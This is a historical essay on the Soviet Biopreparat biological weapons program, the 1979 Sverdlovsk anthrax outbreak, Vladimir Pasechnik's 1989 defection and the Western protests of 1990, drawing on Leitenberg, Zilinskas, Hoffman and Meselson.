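# The exposure of the Soviet Biopreparat program by defectors and the failed 1992 trilateral verification process

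## The treaty, the hidden program and the early suspicions

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organization, founded in 1973 or 1974, that researched, developed and produced biological weapons under pharmaceutical cover. It was part of the largest known biological weapons program in history. From 1975 that program breached the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Western governments suspected this for years but could not prove it. Then two senior insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik told the British what he knew in 1989, and Ken Alibek told the Americans more in 1992. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to settle the remaining doubts by visiting each other's sites. By 1996 the visits and the talks had collapsed.

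### What the treaty bans and what it left out

Diplomats in Geneva had negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together for years when Britain proposed separating them and banning biological weapons first. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon backed the proposal and said the United States would give up its own biological weapons whatever other states did. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Soviet negotiators resisted a separate treaty until 1971, then worked out the final text with the Americans. According to Leitenberg (2014), *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two sides dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. (Milton Leitenberg also wrote a long history of the Soviet program with Raymond Zilinskas, based largely on interviews with people who had worked in it.) The treaty opened for signature on 10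 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Article I forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed for their hostile use. There is no list of banned organisms. Legality depends on purpose, which makes violations hard to detect. A vaccine maker and a weapons plant can keep the same bacterium in the same kind of tank, and a state may lawfully grow dangerous germs to test its vaccines and protective gear. Arms-control specialists call a site whose equipment can serve either purpose a dual-use facility. The main signs of a weapons plant are quantity, paperwork, and equipment that doesn't fit its stated product,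 and an outsider can see little of this without going inside.

The treaty gave no party the right to inspect another's facilities. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, notes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm Conference of 1986, so a BWC with inspections was probably not possible in 1972. A government that suspected a violation had two options. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a party can take a complaint, with its evidence, to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto as a permanent member. The Council may then open an investigation, which all parties have promised to assist.

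The American, British and Soviet (now Russian) governments are the BWC's depositaries. Their role is mostly clerical. They receive other states' instruments of ratification and have no special power to police the treaty, though it could not enter into force until all three had ratified it. One of the depositaries, the Soviet Union, broke the treaty on a larger scale than any other state, and the other two eventually confronted it.

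### The expansion of the Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was going badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons: most senior officials in the Ministry of Defense thought nuclear weapons had far outclassed all others, and Soviet biology had barely recovered from Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, later a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the military command had considered closing the program down.

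Two men reversed this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young and well-connected biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, told Party leaders that the new Western techniques of genetic engineering had military uses. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program from within the General Staff, pressed the case there. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and research money. He supposedly remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quote may be apocryphal.

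Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas says only that the decision was made sometime between 1969 and 1971. The contemporary Soviet documents are still secret, and the people who have talked came from Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn what happened at the top. There is no serious doubt that the expansion happened, but the evidence for who persuaded whom, and why, is much thinner.

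At compulsory briefings, KGB officers justified the program to weapons scientists by telling them that the United States was still doing offensive work, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude. The Americans had tried to show that they had stopped. In August 1972 they let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues walk through former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, but Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Earlier, the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false reports through a double agent, and after November 1969 some of those reports claimed that a covert American program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish",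 though he concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and senior weapons scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

The best-known explanation for why the Soviet Union signed the treaty while expanding the banned program comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who advised Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko at the time and later defected. In a 1985 memoir, which Leitenberg quotes at length, he wrote that the military opposed any agreement while Gromyko wanted one for its propaganda value. The generals' answer was to go ahead and sign: "without international controls, who would know anyway?" He wrote that the Politburo approved. This is the recollection of one diplomat who had no part in the weapons work, but it fits the sequence of events very well.

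The 15th Directorate, a new department of the General Staff, ran the enlarged program. The program had four main parts, in the Ministry of Defense, the Ministry of Agriculture, the Ministry of Health and the new Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a military test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Defense had the oldest institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The Ministry of Agriculture's part dealt with diseases of livestock and crops. Several institutes and production plants under the Agriculture and Health ministries also worked for Biopreparat.

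At least seven or eight of the sites were reserve plants, meant to stand ready and begin production only if ordered to in anticipation of a major war. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have produced thousands of tons of agent within a year of such an order. This mattered later because a state that relies on reserve plants does not need a large stockpile that inspectors could find.

The first detailed public description of Biopreparat, which Leitenberg relays, appeared in the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in April 1992. A 1973 Central Committee directive set up the organization. Zilinskas traces it to a top-secret edict of 1971, so the order to create it may have come well before the organization did. Its first head was General V. I. Ogarkov, and people inside called it "Ogarkov's system". The Ministry of Defense supplied technical documents and acted as the customer.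 By 1991 a headquarters of 150 managers, who were officers on loan from the military, oversaw 18 institutes, five plants and a large storage site in Siberia.

Estimates of staff numbers vary widely, partly because people count different things. The newspaper gave Biopreparat 25,000 workers, of whom 1,000 were scientists. Higher figures have since become common, with 30,000 to 40,000 for Biopreparat alone and up to 65,000 for the whole program, including the ministries. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had headed the military's biological defense work since 1985, claimed in September 1992 that only 400 scientists in Russia were doing the research. Late in 1994 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was still giving a range of 6,500 to 25,000 workers at 20 facilities, which Leitenberg took as a sign that little was known about which sites were doing what. Staff numbers at some institutes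 are better documented. About 400 people worked at Biopreparat's laboratory in Leningrad, 1,200 at Obolensk near Moscow, and over 3,000 at Koltsovo in Siberia, where perhaps a tenth were senior scientists.

None of these totals counts only weapons workers, because Biopreparat also made a wide range of civilian products. In 1996 Leitenberg could find no information on what share of its staff did banned work. Even so, he judged the Soviet research effort to be at least ten times the size the American one had been at its peak in the late 1960s.

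### Civilian cover, clearances and idle production lines

Despite its size, the program stayed largely hidden for over fifteen years, partly because much of its cover was real. Biopreparat's factories sold medicines, and some of its enterprises, including two in Vilnius, reportedly did no weapons work and served as camouflage. Money passed through civilian ministries. Individual weapons sites had a cover story, which Soviet security officers called a legend, that presented them as civilian. As late as the end of 1992, the Russian Foreign Ministry claimed to know nothing of Biopreparat's operations, and the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, called it "one of the best-guarded secrets in the old Soviet Union".

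The program was kept just as secret inside the state. Zilinskas reports that it had a higher classification than the nuclear program because nuclear weapons were legal. Access required a special "F" clearance, which very few officials or officers held when the leadership was making its decision. Between 1990 and 1993, the American researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy. The two volumes of results deal mostly with nuclear weapons and include some discussion of chemical ones, but the words "biology" and "biological" never appear, which is indirect evidence of how well the secrecy worked.

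Such compartments also limit what a defector can reveal. A laboratory director might know his own institute thoroughly but almost nothing about how the army meant to use what the institute made. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists about war plans, the scientists gave educated guesses based on remarks by military colleagues.

The program's reserve equipment stood mothballed in special workshops, usually inside working biochemical plants, so from above the sites looked like ordinary factories. Berdsk, Omutninsk and the Progress plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan all had such workshops, and the ministries of Agriculture and Health had plants of their own. Even an idle production line would not have proved much to a visitor, because the Soviet defense industry as a whole kept reserve lines that managers could not legally sell or convert.

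### The Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979

The program became visible only once, through an accident. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Compound 19, the Ministry of Defense's microbiology institute, stood in the same part of the city. It took fifteen years to convince most people that the outbreak was connected to the institute, and for part of that time some well-qualified Western scientists were inclined to doubt it.

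The first reports were rumors, including a short item in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979 that claimed a germ accident had killed thousands. Declassified documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that US agencies were cautious at first. That month the CIA noted an émigré's report of 40 to 60 deaths, treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation, and found the evidence insufficient. After more detailed reports appeared early in 1980, analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister. In a memorandum from about this time, the CIA described the evidence for a weapons agent as circumstantial but "compelling".

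US officials raised the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak with Moscow in March 1980. The Soviet news agency TASS replied on 24 March that people had eaten tainted meat, that anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and that the Americans were stirring up the arms race. The US State Department found this reply unsatisfactory and proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists. The Soviet authorities continued to blame tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk, which was a closed military area.

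The meat story was somewhat plausible. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak presented a full account in the United States. They reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases.

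American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure, but deaths had continued for nearly two months. They therefore proposed that airborne spores caused the first deaths and contaminated meat caused the later ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to review the material. He saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in it, which counted against the meat explanation and made him distrust the sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying toxins called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigations that Meselson took part in later helped show that this charge was unsubstantiated.

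After talks in Moscow in 1986, Meselson told US officials that the Soviet account "seemed to hang together" but needed checking. By 1988 he was calling it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. State Department officials complained that he had not asked his hosts "tough questions". In a 1988 report subtitled "The Deception Continues", the CIA attacked the details of the Soviet account. Men made up a suspiciously large share of the reported cases. The Soviets explained that the head of a household got the biggest helping of meat, and that ulcers and gastritis from drinking made men more susceptible.

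I think it is fair to say that neither camp could have settled the question from a distance.

Meselson kept asking for access, and political change in the Soviet Union eventually made it possible. In 1990 Russian newspapers began printing interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat explanation. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, now led Russia. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the outbreak came from an accident at a military installation, and in April he signed a law granting pensions to the victims' families. In May he said in a newspaper interview that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

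Yeltsin's statement was weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was passing on what the KGB had told him and added no details. The chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament then publicly doubted that the military facility was the source. Fieldwork settled the matter. Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), published in *Science*, reported the results.

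The team's first problem was that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. They rebuilt the list of victims from other sources:

- a government list of 68 dead, which officials had drawn up from KGB records to compensate families
- household interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors
- grave markers, 61 of which carried names on the government list
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
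- hospital screening lists covering about 110 patients, and full case histories for 5 survivors

The sources agreed well enough for the team to tabulate 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The investigators next mapped where people were likely to have been during the day in the week of 2 April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 people, and placed 57 of these in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as truck driver, that might have taken them through it.

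The team dated the exposure using five victims who lived and worked well away from the area but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next door to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they had most likely breathed the spores in the daytime that week. According to wind records the team obtained from the city's airport, between that Monday and the first recorded illnesses the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports. When the team extended the line into the countryside, it ran through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 km away.

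This also explained the long run of deaths. If everyone had breathed in spores on 2 April, the longest gap between exposure and illness in a fatal case was 43 days. In older experiments, monkeys had fallen ill up to about 90 days after exposure. The American analysts had been right about the source but wrong to think they needed bad meat to explain the later deaths. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Meselson, who had found the Soviet account plausible six years earlier, now spoke of "definitive proof".

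Some Russian officials continued to deny that the anthrax came from the base. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reprint, Yevstigneyev asked how people could have fallen ill 50 km away while nobody on the base did, and argued that the effects of a single release would have ended within two or three days. He preferred to blame sabotage meant to discredit the institute. The 1994 data count against his arguments. The government's list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and the illnesses 50 km away were in animals. His two-or-three-day limit is a more extreme version of the mistake the American analysts had made.

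In their study, Meselson and colleagues could not determine what Compound 19 had been doing or what caused the release. They estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that a defensive laboratory might plausibly hold. The DIA had put the figure at up to 10 kilograms in 1986, and US weapons veterans scoffed at the new estimate. The size of the release mattered because the treaty allowed vaccine research but banned mass production. Only people from inside the program explained the compound's work and the cause of the accident. Alibek later described the compound as an industrial producer of anthrax, and others traced the accident to maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. The death toll remains uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review, cites witnesses who put it at about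 105.

### What Western intelligence had by the mid-1980s

Before Sverdlovsk, US intelligence had little evidence of a Soviet biological weapons program. A 1954 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the American agencies, showed no knowledge of any specific program. According to Leitenberg, a 1963 estimate credited the Soviet Union with active research but reported no identified factory and no evidence of stockpiles. It added that existing vaccine plants could produce agents in large quantities, which was largely correct.

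By late 1981 an interagency group had reviewed all the information on Sverdlovsk and concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still held some anthrax for weapons purposes, but that it was only "possible" that an active weapons program continued at the site. The US government was firmer in public. From 1984 it listed the Soviet Union every year as in breach of the BWC, and in 1986 the DIA argued in a published booklet that the scale of Soviet work went beyond any peaceful or protective need and that Soviet scientists were using new biotechnology in weapons. Over the years, press leaks had also identified at least six suspect facilities outside the declared military system. These charges proved correct, though Wampler and Blanton observe that they understated the problem.

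Governments responded to these suspicions with protests. In 1980 American officials asked Moscow for explanations and opened consultations with the British. Around 1982 State Department lawyers wrote a 15-page memorandum on how to formally charge the Soviet Union with violating the treaty. But no government filed a complaint with the Security Council, and no Western government got anyone inside a Soviet site.

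The reasons must partly be inferred. The Soviet Union would have vetoed action on a complaint. The strongest evidence concerned a single anthrax accident, which was compatible with lawful vaccine work, as Meselson and other scientists pointed out at the time. Washington had also made its accusations about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain together, so doubts about one spread to the other. Relations were bad enough after the invasion of Afghanistan that Soviet spokesmen could dismiss the accusations as propaganda. In private, the agencies' analysts described a program at the suspect site as possible, which would have made it hard to demand that the Soviet Union close it.

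They lacked a witness who had worked in the program. Shevchenko's memoir had been published by 1985, but his information came from conversations with Defense Ministry officials. At the 1986 BWC review conference, the Soviet ambassador assured the other parties that his country had no biological weapons and was not working to develop them. The parties agreed there to exchange data on certain laboratories, and in October 1987 the Soviet government submitted its first declaration, which listed five laboratories under the Ministry of Defense. In 1989, a later Soviet declaration and Pasechnik revealed Biopreparat's institutes at Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad.

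## What Vladimir Pasechnik revealed in 1989

Vladimir Pasechnik was the first senior Biopreparat scientist to tell a Western government what the organization was for. He directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, and asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. By April 1990, his account had led the American president and the British prime minister to authorize a formal protest to Moscow.

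### A physicist in a weapons program

Pasechnik was born in Stalingrad in 1937 and grew up in Leningrad after the war. He trained as a physicist, then studied the biological uses of polymers. He was interested in developing new antibiotics, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, his *New York Times* obituary (Saxon, 2001). In 1974 the Ministry of Defense offered him a laboratory of his own. He got an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the best people available, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, his *Guardian* obituary (Wright, 2001). *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, a *Spectator* article based on an interview with him (Urban, 1993), reports that the institute only began work in earnest in 1980, after years of fighting the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and property.

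Pasechnik said he had thought the job was civilian when he took it. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) reports that he grew suspicious when military officers who specialized in biological warfare arrived at the institute. He told Urban that nobody ever stated the institute's purpose to him directly and that he worked it out from top-secret documents he received as director.

At first Pasechnik accepted that the Soviet Union had to keep pace with American work, as KGB officers were telling scientists across the program. When he stopped believing this, he tried to steer his institute toward medicine. According to The Times, the authorities would not let him test a new compound as a cancer drug and had it used in the plague research instead. By 1988 he was planning to leave.

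Pasechnik later said that he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. He gave this account years afterwards, with the permission of the government that had taken him in, and he had good reason to put his motives in a good light. His claim that he learned only after defecting that a treaty banned the work is the hardest part to accept, but it isn't absurd. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, one of the British officials who debriefed Pasechnik, said that some of the Soviet staff he later met had probably never heard of the BWC. Wright reports a weaker claim, that Pasechnik was unaware of the ban "for a long time". If he didn't know, that did little to weaken his testimony, because whether work violates Article I of the BWC depends on its purpose, which he could describe without having read the article.

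### Paris, October 1989

Accounts of the escape agree in outline but differ on the details. Saxon writes that Pasechnik, who had never been allowed abroad, volunteered to finish a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment, and that his superiors let him travel to Toulouse to sign the contracts as a reward for past performance. According to the Times, his second job as general manager of an organization called Pharmpribor required him to go to France, where he slipped away from his KGB minder. Wright says he was attending a scientific conference, and Urban says he was on a business trip to Britain.

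Most of these accounts mention the British embassy in Paris. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) adds that British intelligence verified Pasechnik's identity within a few hours and flew him to England, where he spent several years in a safe house answering questions. His wife and children could join him only later.

Published dates for Pasechnik's defection range from March to October 1989. One paper by Zilinskas gives March, his 2006 article gives only the year, and Saxon says summer. October is almost certainly right. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) quotes a May 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the defense industries, that refers to Pasechnik's defection "in France in October, 1989". Zaikov misled Gorbachev about much else in the memorandum, but he had nothing to gain by changing the date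 or the country.

The other evidence also supports an autumn defection. Davis remembered Pasechnik arriving in autumn, and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, narrows the date to late October. The Soviet leadership issued its first known orders in response on 6 December. If Pasechnik had disappeared in March, the leadership would have waited nine months to react.

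### What he told the British

Analysts had been debating whether any Soviet germ weapons would be tactical, meant for the battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a war by striking the enemy's homeland. Soon after Pasechnik arrived, Davis, who worked for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, and his superior received a message indicating that the Soviet program, or a large part of it, was strategic. The message dismayed Davis. He linked the strategic program above all to plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and could be used against large civilian populations.

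Over the following months, Pasechnik revealed that Biopreparat was a front for a weapons program that had run continuously since the early 1970s. Its institute at Obolensk handled the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, Koltsovo worked on lethal viruses, and the Leningrad institute studied how to make agents more effective as weapons. The Leningrad laboratories used harmless vaccine strains because the institute was in the middle of a city. Animal trials took place on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Broadly, the research aimed to develop diseases that an enemy's doctors could not treat and to find better ways of delivering them.

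Pasechnik said that Biopreparat's council decided in 1984 to begin very intensive work on plague in 1985. He also said the council had discussed what he called "subversion activity", in which special forces or terrorists would release a disease and the government behind them would deny it.

Pasechnik told Urban that the attempt to make plague resistant to antibiotics had not yet succeeded when he left, though officials and journalists later talked about a Soviet "super plague". When asked whether a super plague existed, Davis said it was very difficult to tell. He thought the Soviets had gone a long way toward one, and that the West had to assume they had succeeded or come close.

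Soviet officials had also begun preparing to deceive foreign inspectors before Pasechnik left. They expected a ban on chemical weapons to bring inspections and thought checks under the BWC might follow. On 6 October 1989 the Central Committee decided to redirect the research to defensive work, supposedly to meet the country's treaty obligations. The same decision called for preserving "parity" in military biology. By the following spring, officials were preparing three laboratories at Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad for visitors.

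As director in Leningrad, Pasechnik was well placed to describe the cover stories. As cover, his institute claimed to develop vaccines and methods of crop protection. Davis later said that the highest level of the Soviet government had authorized the deception and that officials had been thinking about it for many years, though he did not say how much of this he had learned from Pasechnik.

### What he knew and what he had to guess

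Pasechnik was most reliable on his own institute. He could describe its projects year by year, its test chambers, and who ran them. He had also read secret documents on the program's aims and knew what Biopreparat's council had ordered. He knew less about the other laboratories, but still knew them well. Hoffman reports that Pasechnik had a sharp memory and had spent many hours visiting the microbiology institutes and taking notes on their work.

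Pasechnik knew much less about production. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues took comfort in this, because Pasechnik had not been personally involved in making weapons and much of what he could tell Western agencies would be "hearsay at best". Hoffman also writes that Pasechnik brought the British no information about weapons production. This is a reason to be wary of production figures in some articles about him. Wright, for example, gives a weekly Soviet capacity for plague in 1987 without giving a source.

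Pasechnik reasoned as a scientist about how the weapons would be used. He doubted that plague shells would help an army much, because a battle could be over before the soldiers fell ill. He thought that such weapons might kill about half the inhabitants of a city and cause panic across the country. He also believed that many high-ranking officials must have known what Biopreparat was for, given how the Soviet command system worked. That is a sensible inference, but it doesn't establish what any particular official knew.

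The program's compartmentalization limited what Pasechnik knew. Zilinskas points out that Pasechnik and the insiders who followed him could describe only the ostensibly civilian part of the program. As of 2006, nobody from the Ministry of Defense had spoken truthfully in public about the military part, which Zilinskas considers larger and more important. Alibek, who defected three years after Pasechnik, had a better overview of Biopreparat, but he too came from the civilian side. Even an accurate account from Pasechnik could therefore reveal little about the army's institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

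### How officials tested his account

Western governments knew little about Pasechnik, and Wright says they treated his information with caution at first. The check in Paris confirmed only his identity. The British then questioned him at length. Hoffman describes officials working long hours from October 1989 through February 1990 to sift what he told them, and Davis recalled that colleagues from several other areas took part.

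The British could compare Pasechnik's answers with what they already knew. Before he arrived, Davis said, the analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the program and some of the details, but not enough to settle the question of weapons. In a chapter on the case in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*, David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the later inspections, called this earlier intelligence invaluable for evaluating Pasechnik's credibility. Pasechnik had presumably never seen the Western files, so if he put a suspect institute in the right place and described work that matched the fragments on file, he was unlikely to be making it up.

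The Americans became involved very early. Reports of the debriefings reached Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control director, before the agency had formally circulated them. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist who could judge whether the science made sense, as most intelligence officers could not, went to Britain to interview Pasechnik. He came away convinced that Pasechnik was genuine and shocked by what he had heard about smallpox.

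MacEachin also asked the CIA's technical teams to use satellite data to locate the facilities and check other details. The images could confirm that a building stood where Pasechnik said it did, but not what people did inside it. His central claim, that the work was for weapons, still depended on his word and on how consistent the rest of his story was.

The most serious doubt was about whether the Soviet Union would want biological weapons, and had little to do with Pasechnik's honesty. MacEachin, like British policy officials, had long assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother to build biological ones. He also had what he considered authoritative information that professional Soviet officers thought germs and gas were useless on a battlefield. That information may have been accurate, but very few officers were cleared to know about the program, so the opinion of most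 officers was poor evidence of what the 15th Directorate was doing.

In February 1990 MacEachin told the "ungroup", a circle of senior arms control officials at the White House so secret that it did not formally exist, that a high-level source had described a vast biological weapons program hidden inside a civilian organization. He called the source credible but said the claims were still being checked. He said Pasechnik had given so many details that it had to be possible to corroborate some of them. He warned that even partial corroboration would put every arms control agreement with Moscow at risk until the two governments resolved the problem.

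Officials in London sent papers on the debriefings to the top of the government. By April 1990, according to Davis, President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher had authorized the protest that their ambassadors delivered in May. This is the best available evidence of when the government accepted Pasechnik's testimony. Davis did not say which details had matched. Before Pasechnik arrived, Davis had also been sure that the program existed, so his recollections are not neutral. MacEachin's are more persuasive on this point because he had initially assumed the opposite.

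Soviet documents that were unavailable to London and Washington at the time support Pasechnik's account. Hoffman found them among the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. The order of 6 December 1989 required the ministry in charge of Biopreparat to have its facilities ready for possible foreign inspection by 1 July 1990, "to prevent undesirable consequences" from the defection. Officials would have had little reason to hurry if Pasechnik had been inventing things. In May 1990, Zaikov assured Gorbachev that Pasechnik was "a narrow specialist" who could not give away the program's technical achievements, but conceded in the same memorandum that he knew the content of the secret research and the locations of the organizations doing it.

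Kelly concluded that the later visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the inspectors saw. Pasechnik knew the first four sites well, so the visits are weaker evidence for his account of places he had only heard of.

### Was the program ten times larger than suspected?

American estimates from before 1989 dealt with whether a Soviet program existed and which sites might belong to it. This makes it hard to find a baseline for the claim, made in many short accounts, that Pasechnik showed the program to be ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

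Site counts allow only a rough comparison. Leitenberg's total of 40 to 50 is about seven or eight times the six or so suspect sites named in press leaks, but the press list was partial, and the historian's count draws on many witnesses besides Pasechnik. Staff numbers are no better, because five years after Pasechnik defected, the top of the DIA's range for the workforce was still almost four times the bottom. Nobody could have measured a tenfold error in 1989.

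"Ten times" is best read as a figure of speech. Writers may have borrowed the number from Leitenberg, who used it to compare the Soviet research effort with the American one. Davis rejected an interviewer's suggestion that the West had had no idea, but Pasechnik clearly raised Western estimates of the program's scale and ambition, most of all among people like MacEachin who had doubted that there was much of a program.

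### Why a witness succeeded where the file had failed

By the mid-1980s, Kelly wrote, Britain and the United States had "an impressive catalogue of intelligence information" about Soviet biological work. But in his judgment, it took Pasechnik's defection to provide information about the nature and scale of that work credible enough to get the attention of top policymakers. Davis similarly said that he and his colleagues had believed in the program for years but could not substantiate their case until Pasechnik defected.

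Each item in the file had a possible innocent explanation, and Davis remembered how heavily academics had criticized the analysts' views. Pasechnik's account was much harder to explain away, because he had directed an institute and said that his superiors had ordered him to work on weapons. He could also connect the items in the file, because he knew what work the institutes did for one another.

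Pasechnik's rank and the detail he offered also mattered. Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who had defected years earlier, could report what generals had told him about cheating on the treaty, but he could not name a laboratory and say what went on in it. Pasechnik could, which gave the CIA and the British specific claims to check against their earlier intelligence. Without that intelligence, they would have had far fewer ways to test his account.

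The timing of Pasechnik's defection also helped. Kelly thought an investigation would have been inconceivable before the political changes of the late Soviet years. If Pasechnik had defected in 1982, he might have convinced the same analysts without his account leading to any inspections.

### When the public found out

Although the leaders were convinced, Bush kept the matter secret, largely to avoid weakening Gorbachev. In the spring of 1990 the CIA briefed a few members of Congress and swore them to secrecy, and the story did not leak.

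Sources disagree about when Pasechnik's name became public, but the evidence favors January 1993, at least for Britain. Urban's interview, a joint project with the BBC program *Newsnight*, appeared in *The Spectator* on 23 January 1993, and Urban wrote that the British press had never mentioned Pasechnik's name before. Saxon also says that the British government first let Pasechnik speak in early 1993. Zilinskas says that a British newspaper first identified him in 1994, and cites the journalist James Adams, whose book *The New Spies* told the story that year. Biopreparat itself was no longer a secret by January 1993, since *Komsomolskaya Pravda* had described it in April 1992.

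Urban had also visited the Leningrad institute in December 1992. Pasechnik's successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, but another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him. By then the Russian government had acknowledged to the United Nations that offensive research had gone on in Leningrad, as well as at Obolensk and Koltsovo, which agreed with Pasechnik's account on the main point and contradicted Sventitsky's.

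Pasechnik spent about ten years at a British government microbiology center at Porton Down, then started a company to develop treatments for tuberculosis and other diseases. He died of a stroke in November 2001, at 64.

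## The private protests of 1990 and the Soviet denials

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow secretly delivered a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, based on what Pasechnik had told his debriefers. Over the next fourteen months Western leaders kept raising the matter in private, and Soviet leaders either denied having a biological weapons program or promised to look into it.

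Historians know the Soviet side of this exchange unusually well because Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee staff member, kept his papers. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) traces his career from missile design in Ukraine to the Central Committee's defense industry department. There he helped organize the "Five", a working group of officials from the Defense Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the government's military-industrial commission and the Central Committee. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired the papers the next year. David Hoffman told HuffPost that they recorded what Soviet officials "were saying to each other", rather than what they said in speeches.

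Translations of eight of these papers, dated from December 1989 to August 1990, appeared in 2010 with a commentary by Hoffman. Most come from the officials who handled the diplomacy, so they are better evidence of who was hiding the program than of what its laboratories did.

### The quarrel over Sverdlovsk

American diplomats were privately asking about Soviet germ research before Pasechnik defected. In May 1989 the State Department (1989) cabled further questions about the Sverdlovsk facility, following up on Moscow's reply of the previous August. Moscow had also asked at the same time for fuller information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for research on defense against biological weapons. Soviet and Russian negotiators later demanded reciprocity, meaning equivalent visits to the accusing states' own sites.

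After Pasechnik defected, such questions became much more dangerous for Moscow. The earliest of the eight papers is a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989 on the causes of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It notes that people at home and abroad kept asking about the outbreak, and that a high-level discussion had ended in a decision to keep blaming natural causes. It also hints that the military compound might have been involved. So at least some senior officials had reason to doubt the official story when they decided to keep telling it. This falls far short of proving that they knew about a weapons program, since a defensive laboratory could also have had an accident.

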